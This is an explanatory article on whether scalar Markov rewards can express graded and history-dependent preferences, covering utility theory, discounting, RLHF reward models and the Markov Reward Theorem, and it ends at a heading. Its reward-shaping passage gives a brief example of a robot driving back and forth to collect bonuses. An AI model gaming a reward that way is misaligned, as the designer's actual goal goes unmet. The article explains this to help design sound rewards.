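# Expressing graded preferences in scalar reward functions

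## What it means for a reward to express a graded preference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At every step the agent receives one number, the reward, and it learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. A designer who wants the agent to pursue some goal has to express that goal in those numbers.

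People often want some outcomes slightly more than others and some much more. A *graded preference* specifies both which of two outcomes is better and by how much. A *context-sensitive preference* between two outcomes changes with what came before, what else was possible, or whom one asks. Researchers disagree about whether a reward of one number per step can express such preferences, partly because they mean different things by "express."

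### The decision process

Sutton and Barto (2018) set out the usual formal model in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step.

For example, a robot might carry one parcel across a town. Its state is its position, its battery charge and the time. Its actions are to drive to the next junction, to wait, or to plug in at a charging point. After each action the robot enters a new state, which depends partly on chance (a steep street may drain the battery more than usual), and receives a reward. A run ends in one of three ways: the parcel arrives on time, it arrives late, or it never arrives because the battery dies on the road.

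"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If lateness matters, the robot's state must include the time. A *Markov reward* likewise depends only on the latest step.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards along one history, usually with a discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

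$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the agent maximizes only the next reward, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 it gives later rewards more weight. In a task that never ends, a discount below 1 keeps the sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

Discounting expresses a preference for earlier reward, and it can distort the other preferences. Suppose the robot gets its only reward at the end of a run, 1 for an on-time delivery and 0.8 for a late one. The on-time run takes ten steps and the late run takes twelve. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two returns are about 0.39 and 0.25, so the late delivery is worth 65% of the on-time one instead of the 80% the designer specified. Delivery runs always end, so no discount is needed, and from here on $\gamma = 1$.

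A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Because of chance, one policy can lead to many histories, so it is in effect a lottery whose prizes are histories. The agent's objective is the expected return, which is the average return over those histories, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the robot has two policies. *Recharge* stops at a charging point and always delivers late. *Dash* drives straight to the address and arrives on time with probability 80%, but otherwise the battery dies.

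### Order and strength

The robot's owner prefers an on-time delivery to a late one, and a late delivery to none. This information is *ordinal*, so any three numbers in descending order can represent it. If each action's result were certain, this ordering would be enough, because the robot could choose the action with the best outcome.

The order of the outcomes does not determine whether the robot should dash or recharge. With rewards of 100, 1 and 0, dash has an expected return of 80 and recharge has 1, so the robot should dash. If the middle reward is 99 instead, the order is the same, but the robot should recharge because that now has the higher expected return, 99 against 80. The choice depends on where "late" lies between the two extremes. This is *cardinal* information, which gives the ratios of the differences between outcomes as well as their order.

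The owner can supply it by choosing between lotteries. Suppose the owner is indifferent between "late for certain" and a lottery of 80% on time and 20% undelivered. Write $u$ for utility, and set $u(\text{on time}) = 1$ and $u(\text{undelivered}) = 0$. Indifference means equal expected utility, so

$$u(\text{late}) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8.$$

The step from undelivered to late is 0.8 and the step from late to on time is 0.2, so the first is worth four times the second. For an owner who broke even at 50%, the two steps would be equal. In general, a break-even probability of $p$ makes the first step worth $p/(1-p)$ times the second.

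*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more about a person's utilities than their order. John von Neumann rediscovered it and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

Strength of preference turns out to need no vocabulary beyond preference itself, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show with a few lines of algebra. "A beats B by $\alpha$ times as much as C beats D" means $u(A) - u(B) = \alpha\,(u(C) - u(D))$. Move the negative terms across, divide by $1+\alpha$, and the claim becomes an indifference (written $\sim$) between two lotteries:

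$$\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}A + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}D \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}B + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}C.$$

For the robot, let A and D both be "late", B "undelivered", C "on time", and $\alpha = 4$. The left side is then a certain late delivery. The right side is a 20% chance of no delivery and an 80% chance of delivery on time, which is the owner's lottery. So a graded preference among outcomes amounts to a plain ranking of lotteries over those outcomes.

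However, the four-to-one ratio describes the owner's choices among gambles. An owner who dislikes gambling itself would demand better odds before giving up the certain late delivery, so the ratio would reflect both that dislike and how bad the owner considers lateness.

### Why a reward of 7 means nothing by itself

The values 1 and 0 for the two extremes were a free choice. Multiply every utility by the same positive number, or add the same constant to each, and every lottery keeps its place in the ranking:

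| Utility | On time | Late | Undelivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| $10u - 3$ | 7 | 5 | −3 |
| $10u - 1$ | 9 | 7 | −1 |
| $10u + 7$ | 17 | 15 | 7 |

All four rows describe the same owner, and in each the step from undelivered to late is four times the step from late to on time. But a 7 stands for the best outcome in the second row, the middle one in the third and the worst in the fourth.

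In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) use a distinction from linguistics to explain what a reward of 7 means. Rewards, and the rule for adding them up into a value, are part of a goal's *syntax*, or form. Its *semantics*, or meaning, is the preference over policies that the numbers refer to. Two reward functions with different numbers mean the same thing if they order the policies in the same way, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event. The distinction separates two easily confused questions: which preferences a given kind of reward can express, and which kind is convenient to compute with.

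Abel and Ho's example of a change in form that keeps the meaning is reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards for intermediate progress. Keeping the meaning here requires only that the best behaviour stay the same, which is a weaker standard than preserving the whole order of policies. They cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that the added rewards must be differences in some potential, or the best behaviour may change. Suppose the robot earned a bonus for every junction it drove towards the address and lost nothing for driving away. It could then go back and forth, collecting bonuses until the battery ran out. A matching penalty for every junction in the wrong direction would cancel those bonuses.

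Moving the zero point of utilities for whole outcomes leaves preferences unchanged, but moving the zero point of rewards for single steps can change them. Sutton and Barto contrast tasks that never end with tasks that do in a pair of exercises. In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the value of every state by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the states' relative values stay the same. In a task that ends, longer runs receive the constant more times. Suppose the designer adds 1 to each of the robot's rewards. The on-time run takes ten steps and the late run twelve, as before, and say that a failed run takes twenty. The returns of 1, 0.8 and 0 become 11, 12.8 and 20, so the owner's worst outcome now has the highest return. Bowling and colleagues' theorem likewise determines the Markov reward up to a positive scale factor, but does not allow adding a constant.

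### The axioms of expected utility

Inferring utilities from preferences over lotteries assumes that we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the expected values rank all the lotteries correctly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found four conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for this.

*Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, the owner either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is itself a view, so completeness rules out having no view at all.

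*Transitivity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

*Independence* means that if the owner prefers A to B, the owner also prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions. For example, a 10% chance that the customer cancels the order, whatever the robot does, should not reverse the owner's preference between dash and recharge.

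*Continuity* means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The owner's 80% is such a break-even point.

By the theorem, preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the owner weakly prefers A to B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. This function is unique up to scale and zero point.

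With finitely many outcomes, the axioms suffice for roughly the following reason. The best outcome is assigned utility 1 and the worst 0. By continuity, each outcome in between has a break-even mixture of the best and worst. By independence, replacing every prize in a lottery with its break-even mixture makes the lottery neither better nor worse. Every lottery then gives the best outcome with a probability equal to the lottery's expected utility, and the worst outcome otherwise. The owner prefers whichever lottery has the larger chance of the best outcome.

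The theorem assigns utilities to whole histories. Splitting those utilities into rewards that depend only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a minimal account of rationality, a standard for how a person's attitudes should fit together, whatever that person wants. The entry does not say that people meet this standard, and whether every goal has to meet it is disputed.

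Designers still rely on the theorem. Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences* that it justifies, in theory, building scalar reward functions from human preferences. But it also introduces assumptions that are hard to satisfy in practice, because people's preferences change with experience and even the visual layout of the options can influence a choice.

### Strength from noisy comparisons

In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, rather than choosing between lotteries. A reward model, usually a language model with one numerical output, then learns to predict their picks, and its output serves as the reward.

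The link between picks and numbers is the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be picked. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being picked, rising to 88% for a lead of 2 and 98% for a lead of 4. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed picks most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that such data can identify only differences in reward, since adding the same constant to both rewards leaves every probability unchanged.

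Under this model, the scale of the rewards reflects how consistently people choose. Doubling all the rewards, for example, turns a 73% preference into an 88% one. But consistency is different from the strength of preference that lotteries reveal. With the owner's utilities of 1 and 0.8, the formula predicts that the owner will pick the late delivery over the punctual one 45% of the time, which no owner would do. If the owner always picks the punctual delivery, the best-fitting difference in reward grows without limit, even though the owner may care very little about the delay. Consistency of choice tracks strength of preference only if people err less as the stakes rise, and do so in exactly the way the formula assumes.

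The lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists further problems with preference data. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and can become intransitive when the options are complex. A reward model also compresses several qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, into one number.

### The best policy, all policies, all histories

When a designer knows the owner's preferences, whether a reward function expresses them depends on how much detail it must capture. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the agent, and consider tasks specified at several levels of detail.

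At a minimum, a reward function should make the right policy optimal. Abel and colleagues find that defining a task only by its goal or its optimal policy is too coarse. For example, in a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, defining the task as reaching the goal as quickly as possible doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing at the start forever. They therefore generalise the definition to a set of acceptable policies, each of which must score higher than every policy outside the set.

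A still more detailed requirement is that the reward rank all policies correctly. A *policy order* ranks all policies from worst to best, with ties allowed, and a reward expresses it when the policies' expected returns give the same ranking. One can instead require the returns to rank histories correctly, which suits a task such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, the halfway point within twenty".

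The robot example shows how a reward can meet some of these demands and not others. Suppose the robot has one more policy, *tram lane*, a shortcut that always delivers on time but is unlikely to be discovered early in training. Suppose also that the day is cold, so dash now succeeds only 70% of the time. One designer sets the reward for a late delivery at 0.8, which agrees with the owner's utilities, and another sets it at 0.5.

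| Policy | Result | Expected return if late = 0.8 | Expected return if late = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram lane | On time for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Recharge | Late for certain | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Dash | 70% on time, 30% undelivered | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both designers have ranked the three kinds of history correctly and made tram lane optimal, but only the designer who wrote 0.8 agrees with the owner about recharge and dash. Nobody will notice this difference if training finds the tram lane, but if training stops before that, the other designer's robot will dash and three parcels in ten will not arrive.

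In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compare rewards by the policy orders they can express. A main reason they give is that training an agent to the true optimum is sometimes infeasible, and a reward that orders all policies correctly is then more likely to guide learning well than one that is right only about the best policies. They add that a policy order contains strictly more information than a division into acceptable and unacceptable policies, which omits all differences within each class.

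A ranking of histories is ordinal, so a reward can reproduce it while getting the strength of every preference wrong. A ranking of policies also reflects those strengths, because policies are lotteries over histories. This difference between the two rankings disappears only when neither the environment nor the policy involves chance, so that each policy leads to one history.

### The reward hypothesis

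Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is the standard wording of the claim that reward can do all this. He proposes that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can aptly be thought of as maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward.

Sutton and Barto support the reward hypothesis mainly with examples of its use. Researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding them in proportion to their forward motion, and a reward of −1 for every step spent in a maze encourages a quick escape. One of their exercises shows that a plausible reward can fail. A designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and finds that the robot stops improving. A slow escape earns the same return as a fast one, so the robot has no incentive to hurry. Even if the hypothesis is true and a suitable reward exists, a designer may not find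 it.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the reward hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the modern field. Defenders of the hypothesis hold that one number suffices for any goal that satisfies the expected-utility axioms and a further condition on time. Advocates of multi-objective methods reply that some goals need several numbers, which the agent should keep separate instead of adding up in advance. Others would do without numerical rewards and build the objective from comparisons alone. Critics of that approach object that bare comparisons leave out how much people care, so designers have to measure the strength of preferences directly. Much of the disagreement is about whether a goal must obey the four expected-utility axioms, and how much work each formalism requires of the person specifying an objective in it.

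## The case that a single reward number suffices

Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. For years its main support was that researchers kept finding rewards that worked. Since 2019 its defenders have also had theorems that specify exactly which preferences a reward can express. The case for a single number now rests mostly on one of these theorems, by Bowling and colleagues.

Reward here is distinct from pleasure. *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's report on a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, describes pleasure and pain as biological signals of reward that can diverge from it. For example, an athlete may endure painful training to reach a later goal.

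### Reward and intelligence

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, propose a second hypothesis, that everything people call intelligence, from perception to language, can be explained as a means of maximizing reward. They warn against confusing it with Sutton's hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as a reward. The second hypothesis is that an agent has to become intelligent to maximize almost any reward in a rich enough environment.

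Suppose an agent earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, it may have to recognize pebbles, understand how tides move them, persuade people to help, and perhaps set up a company. Silver and colleagues' real example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. This reward led it to discover new openings and to play safe when ahead, skills that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

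These examples concern ability, and neither tests whether a reward can express a graded preference. Go has only two results, so any two numbers in the right order express the same preference. Chess also has draws, so someone must decide where a draw lies between a loss and a win.

Silver and colleagues list examples of what rewards can express but don't offer a proof. One number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, a trade-off over time, or an attitude to risk. It can also come from a human judge, which helps with goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Peter Vamplew and colleagues object to using only one number.

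Sutton's hypothesis would matter even to someone who doubts the hypothesis about intelligence. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if this is right, and if every goal is a reward to maximize, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. They set out to settle whether every goal is such a reward, and they list the conditions under which it is.

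### Making the hypothesis precise

Sutton's sentence contains several vague phrases, and Bowling and colleagues replace each with a definition.

"Goals and purposes" are defined as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. A history is a sequence of *transitions*, each pairing what the agent observed with what it did. The definition does not mention the environment, so the parcel robot's owner must have preferences about every conceivable history, including those that the town's streets make impossible.

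The owner prefers policy A to policy B if, from some step onwards, the owner always prefers the lottery over histories that A has produced so far to the one that B has produced. Two policies that lead to the same histories are therefore equally good, even if the robot would have acted differently on streets it never enters.

For "cumulative sum", they let the discount vary. Each transition $t$ has a reward $r(t)$ and its own discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies everything that comes later. The value of a policy after $n$ steps is the expectation of

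$$r(t_1) + \gamma(t_1)\,r(t_2) + \gamma(t_1)\gamma(t_2)\,r(t_3) + \dots$$

up to the $n$th reward. This one formula covers most of the objectives in use. A constant $\gamma$ below 1 is the ordinary discounted return. With $\gamma = 1$ throughout, the formula is a plain total, and a transition with $\gamma(t) = 0$ ends an episode, because nothing after it counts. The formula also covers tasks that never end and have no discount. If one robot averages two deliveries an hour and another averages one, both totals grow without limit, but the first robot's total is larger from some hour onwards.

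Lastly, "well thought of" means that for any such preference there are an $r$ and a $\gamma$ that rank all policies as the owner does. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, show that a weaker standard would prove little. If the goal is only to make one policy optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise. The hypothesis is then true, but the designer has to know the right behaviour in advance.

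### Four axioms already give a reward

If the owner's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assigns a utility $u$ to every history. Bowling and colleagues observe that this already gives a reward. Pay the agent, at each step, the change in utility that the step brings about:

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, and $h \cdot t$ is that history with the transition $t$ appended. Summing the rewards over a whole run cancels the intermediate terms. After three steps, for example, the total is $u(t_1 t_2 t_3) - u(\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the empty history. The total therefore equals the utility of the run minus $u(\varepsilon)$, which is the same for every run.

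Anyone who accepts the four axioms must therefore accept that one number per step can express the goal, including graded preferences. But computing that number may require remembering everything that has happened so far. Suppose the robot has no clock, and unfinished runs have a utility of 0. The reward for handing over the parcel must then be 1 after a short run and 0.8 after a long one, although the robot sees and does the same thing both times. With ten possible transitions, there are ten billion histories of ten steps, and the last reward could differ for each one. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

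### The fifth axiom

A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition, and it exists only if preferences are consistent over time. Bowling and colleagues state this condition as an axiom about strength of preference, using the earlier translation into lotteries to define "A beats B by $\alpha$ times as much as C beats D".

Let $t \cdot A$ be the lottery $A$ with the transition $t$ placed in front of every history in it. The axiom requires that putting $t$ in front multiplies the strength of any preference by one factor, $\gamma(t)$. In utilities,

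$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big).$$

The same translation turns this requirement into an indifference between two lotteries, with no utilities in it:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

Bowling and colleagues call this *Temporal γ-Indifference*. It must hold for every transition $t$ and all lotteries $A$ and $B$, with a factor that may depend on $t$ but not on $A$ or $B$.

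The case $\gamma(t) = 1$ is the easiest to picture. Let $t$ be a night in the depot, $A$ a good run and $B$ a poor one. A fair coin decides which run takes place, and one of the two runs, chosen before the toss, would start with a night in the depot. The axiom requires the owner to be indifferent to which run that is. Since the chance of a night in the depot is one half either way, the owner must mind delaying the good run and delaying the poor run equally.

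The *Markov Reward Theorem* is the result. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ such that the expected value of $u$ ranks all lotteries correctly, with $u(\varepsilon) = 0$ and

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The proof is short. Four axioms supply $u$, and since its zero point is free, it can be set so that the empty history has utility 0. Put $A = h$ and $B = \varepsilon$ into the fifth axiom and take expected utilities on both sides. After multiplying by $1 + \gamma(t)$, what remains is

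$$u(t \cdot h) + \gamma(t)\,u(\varepsilon) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The second term is zero, so defining $r(t) = u(t)$ gives the equation in the theorem. Conversely, the equation implies that $u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)u(A) = r(t)$ for every $A$. This difference is therefore the same for $A$ and $B$, and rearranging gives the fifth axiom.

A later revision of the paper by Bowling and colleagues links to a formalization of the theorem in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The formalization removes doubt that the reward follows from the axioms, but it doesn't establish whether a person's goals satisfy them.

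Under the theorem, the owner's preferences also determine the discount, and therefore whether the task is discounted, episodic or an undiscounted sum of rewards. Engineers often choose a discount for convenience, even though it can distort the preferences they meant to express.

### Reading the reward off an owner's answers

Suppose the robot's work consists of three transitions. It can deliver within the day's time slot ($d$), deliver late that day ($l$), or keep the parcel overnight in a depot that charges for storage ($w$). Set $u(d) = 1$ to fix the scale. The owner then gives four break-even points:

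| For certain | Equally good lottery | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | 80% punctual delivery, 20% nothing | $u(l) = 0.8$ |
| Nothing | 20% punctual delivery, 80% a night in the depot | $u(w) = -0.25$ |
| A night, then punctual delivery | 65% punctual delivery, 35% nothing | $u(w \cdot d) = 0.65$ |
| A night, then late delivery | 47% punctual delivery, 53% nothing | $u(w \cdot l) = 0.47$ |

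The reward for a transition is its utility on its own, so $r(d) = 1$, $r(l) = 0.8$ and $r(w) = -0.25$. The discount for a night in the depot is the factor by which it shrinks a difference between futures:

$$\gamma(w) = \frac{u(w \cdot d) - u(w \cdot l)}{u(d) - u(l)} = \frac{0.65 - 0.47}{1 - 0.8} = 0.9.$$

Any other pair of futures with different utilities must give the same factor. Comparing punctual delivery with nothing, for instance, gives $(0.65 + 0.25)/(1 - 0) = 0.9$. The numbers also predict the owner's answers to new questions. Two nights in the depot followed by a punctual delivery should be worth $-0.25 + 0.9 \times 0.65 = 0.335$, so the owner should break even at 33.5%.

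Suppose the owner's last answer had been 40% instead of 47%, because a customer who has already waited a night minds a late delivery more. The comparison of punctual with late delivery would then give a factor of $0.25/0.2 = 1.25$, while the comparison with nothing would still give 0.9, so no single $\gamma(w)$ fits both. The owner still satisfies the first four axioms, and the history-dependent reward still works, but no reward on these three transitions does. The usual remedy for such a context-sensitive preference is to enlarge the state, here by recording whether the parcel has spent a night in the depot.

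Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that does this kind of elicitation for every transition. It takes each transition once, each transition twice in a row, and the empty history, and sorts them all by preference. It then estimates break-even points between the best and the worst of them, which yield the utilities. The discount follows from the doubled transition, because $u(t \cdot t) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,r(t)$ and therefore

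$$\gamma(t) = \frac{u(t \cdot t)}{u(t)} - 1.$$

For the depot, the owner would find two nights without a delivery 1.9 times as bad as one, which again gives 0.9. The formula divides by the transition's reward, so it fails when that reward is zero. The designer then has to compare two different futures, as in the table.

### Earlier theorems and the second number

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had derived nearly the same equation from seven axioms about preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy. The central axiom, *dynamic consistency*, requires that taking an action not change how an agent ranks its plans for what to do afterward. The resulting equation has a reward and a discount for each state-action pair.

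A single fixed discount cannot represent some preferences. In one example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths at different heights. It can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the high path is worth 50, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the low path 100, and the routes that involve jumps also have assigned values. Pitis uses a discount of 0.9 and fits rewards to the low path and the routes with jumps. Under those rewards, staying on the high path is worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses the preference between them. Pitis proves that the same reversal occurs at every fixed discount below 1.

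A designer who insists on a fixed discount can still get the best policy right. Pitis shows that for any fixed discount, exactly one reward preserves the true values of the best policy and of any single departure from it. However, this reward may rank the other policies wrongly, which Pitis calls potentially serious because an agent may never find the best policy.

Pitis also lets the discount exceed 1, as long as the weight on the distant future eventually shrinks toward zero. For example, a robot that has just collected a donor organ might reasonably give more weight than usual to everything it does next. Earlier economists had ruled this out by requiring every imaginable sequence to have a finite utility, including one action repeated forever with a discount above 1. Pitis replies that an agent need not evaluate impossible sequences, such as a chess game in which the players make the same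 opening move repeatedly.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar equation by adding one axiom to the original four. *Memorylessness* requires that if the owner prefers one lottery over futures to another, that preference holds after any history that leads to the same state. The utility of a transition followed by a future is then $r(t) + m(t)\,u(\text{future})$, where the multiplier $m(t)$ can be any positive number. A designer has to specify two numbers per transition instead of one per history.

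Removing the multiplier requires a stronger axiom, *additivity*, which makes $m(t) = 1$, so that utility is a plain sum of rewards. A planner can then optimize each part of a run separately and ignore the parts that are already fixed. The depot owner's preferences satisfy memorylessness but not additivity, because a night in the depot shrinks the value of what follows. Under a still stronger axiom, utility is the difference between a potential at the end and a potential at the start. This axiom suits goals like winning at chess, where only the final position matters, but not gymnastics, where the performance itself matters.

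Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom contains both weaker conditions. It becomes memorylessness if $\gamma(t)$ can take any positive value, and additivity if $\gamma(t)$ is fixed at 1.

The two groups agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the discount multiplier counts as a second signal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that when preferences are memoryless, reward may not be enough, and the agent may need the multiplier as well. Bowling and colleagues treat the discount as part of what "cumulative sum" means, so for them the hypothesis holds. Their reading fits ordinary usage, since a standard return already includes a discount. But specifying a separate $r(t)$ and $\gamma(t)$ for each transition takes two numbers per step, and anyone who insists on a single number needs some way to combine them.

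### Whose goal it is

Bowling and colleagues also consider goals set by a designer. So far the agent has held the preferences itself, so it can work out the reward from what it observes. They call such goals *subjective*. The parcel robot's goal is what they call *objective*, because the owner has the preferences and sends the robot a number.

An owner may observe things that the robot cannot. If a customer calls to say a parcel arrived crushed, the owner can lower the reward even though the robot's sensors didn't detect the damage. For objective goals, the five axioms apply to the designer's histories, and the reward has to be Markov only in what the designer observes. This considerably widens the range of goals that a reward can express, because the designer can also keep records. An owner who minds a late delivery more if the parcel spent a night in the depot only needs to record where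 it was kept overnight.

The designer can also apply the discounts before sending the reward, so that the agent receives a single number and adds up what it gets. In the depot example, a punctual delivery would earn a reward of 1 on the first day, 0.9 after one night and 0.81 after two. The robot's best choice stays the same, because all its later rewards shrink by the same factor. This works because the designer keeps track of how many nights have passed. A robot that does not count them will receive different rewards for identical deliveries, which makes its rewards harder to predict.

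By the theorem, a goal that no such reward can express must violate one of the five axioms or one of the definitions, and anyone who doubts the hypothesis should be able to say which. Bowling and colleagues do this for the standard objections. They argue that goals with hard constraints violate independence and continuity, and that an example of risk aversion violates the fifth axiom. They answer the objection that people are irrational by distinguishing how people behave from what their goals are.

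### Finding the reward, and learning from it

The theorem guarantees that a reward exists if the preferences satisfy the axioms, but someone still has to find it. The algorithm needs a person who can compare any two lotteries it proposes, and the work grows slightly faster than the number of transitions. That is manageable for a depot with three transitions. But a camera with only a hundred black-or-white pixels can produce about $10^{30}$ different images, and no owner can answer questions about all of them. A designer would have to generalize from a few answers, and the theorem doesn't show how.

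The answers would also have to be precise, and few people know their own preferences exactly enough. Pitis notes that raising a discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, endless reward by more than 10%. In the depot example, the discount changes by 0.001 if the owner's break-even probability for a night followed by a punctual delivery changes by a tenth of a percentage point.

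A reward that ranks policies correctly may still not teach the agent anything. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience an agent will need, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They also hold that an agent can't learn from a long or endless stream of experience without feedback along the way. Abel and colleagues, in their work on Markov reward, leave how a reward affects the course of learning to later research. The theorem is about how a reward ranks policies, and two rewards can rank them identically over complete runs even if the first comes only at the customer's door and the second also comes for progress at every junction. A robot that starts out driving at random may never reach the door, and then the first reward would give it nothing to learn from.

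## Preferences that depend on history, accumulated gains or open options

No Markov reward fitted the preferences of the owner who minded a late delivery more after the parcel had spent a night in the depot. Many everyday preferences also depend on context. A second coffee is usually worth less than the first, someone with savings may take a gamble that a poorer person would refuse, and travellers pay extra for refundable tickets that they end up using anyway. Each of these patterns has led to a proof that Markov rewards can't express some preferences. The usual reply is again to add a record of the past to the state.

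### Ways to state a task

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who chooses rewards for a learning agent, Bob. She can't change the environment or the discount. She considers only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

If Alice specifies a set of acceptable policies, the loose standard requires only that each of them beat every policy outside the set. The strict standard also requires all of them to be optimal.

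If she gives a policy order instead, it may be partial. For example, she might name a few excellent policies and a few dangerous ones, and leave open how the rest compare. A trajectory order ranks histories of a fixed length, and it may also be partial.

### Bread and cheese

For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues give an example that no Markov reward can express. The main example has two states and two actions, and the only acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state.

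Suppose that a robot goes back and forth between two shops and buys either bread or cheese at each. Its owner wants to make sandwiches, so the robot should buy one of each, and the owner doesn't care which shop supplies which. Write $b_1$ and $c_1$ for the rewards for buying bread and cheese at the first shop, and $b_2$ and $c_2$ for the same purchases at the second. The return of a policy is then proportional to its reward at the first shop plus $\gamma$ times its reward at the second. Whatever the rewards are,

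$$(b_1 + \gamma c_2) + (c_1 + \gamma b_2) = (b_1 + \gamma b_2) + (c_1 + \gamma c_2).$$

The two acceptable policies are on the left and the two unacceptable ones are on the right. Both sides have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the other two. If they tie for the best return, all four policies tie. The equation holds for every discount, and Abel and colleagues show that changing where the actions lead doesn't make a suitable reward possible either. The same sum rules out a reward for the corresponding order of two-step histories.

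Skalse and Abate (2024) describe the general pattern in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A Markov reward makes certain actions optimal in each state, and a policy is optimal if it always chooses among them. Any policy that combines the actions of two optimal policies is therefore optimal too, so no Markov reward can express "always go in the same direction" on a grid. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, so is going north in some squares and east in others. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because playing rock every time would do just as well.

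The loose standard is easier to meet. Suppose the owner accepts anything except cheese from both shops. A reward of 1 for bread and 0 for cheese puts the three acceptable policies above the unacceptable one, although it scores two loaves higher than a loaf and a cheese. No reward makes exactly those three policies optimal, because if replacing bread with cheese at either shop left the total reward unchanged, replacing it at both would too, and cheese from both shops would also be optimal.

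Bowling and colleagues reply that preferences like the one in the sandwich example violate their fifth axiom. The robot's owner prefers cheese next if the robot has just bought bread, and bread next if it has just bought cheese. The axiom allows an earlier step to weaken a preference about what follows, even to indifference, but not to reverse it.

In Abel and colleagues' other example, Bob starts in the left-hand state, and action 2 keeps him there. Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right. But Bob never reaches the right-hand state under this policy, so taking action 2 in both states leads to the same history and has the same return under every reward.

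This example is less troubling. Bowling and colleagues exclude this kind of preference by definition, since they compare policies only by the histories they produce, and Pitis has an axiom against it. If Alice cares about the right-hand state because Bob might slip and end up there, the environment should include that chance. The two policies would then produce different histories, and a reward could distinguish them.

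### Testing whether a reward exists

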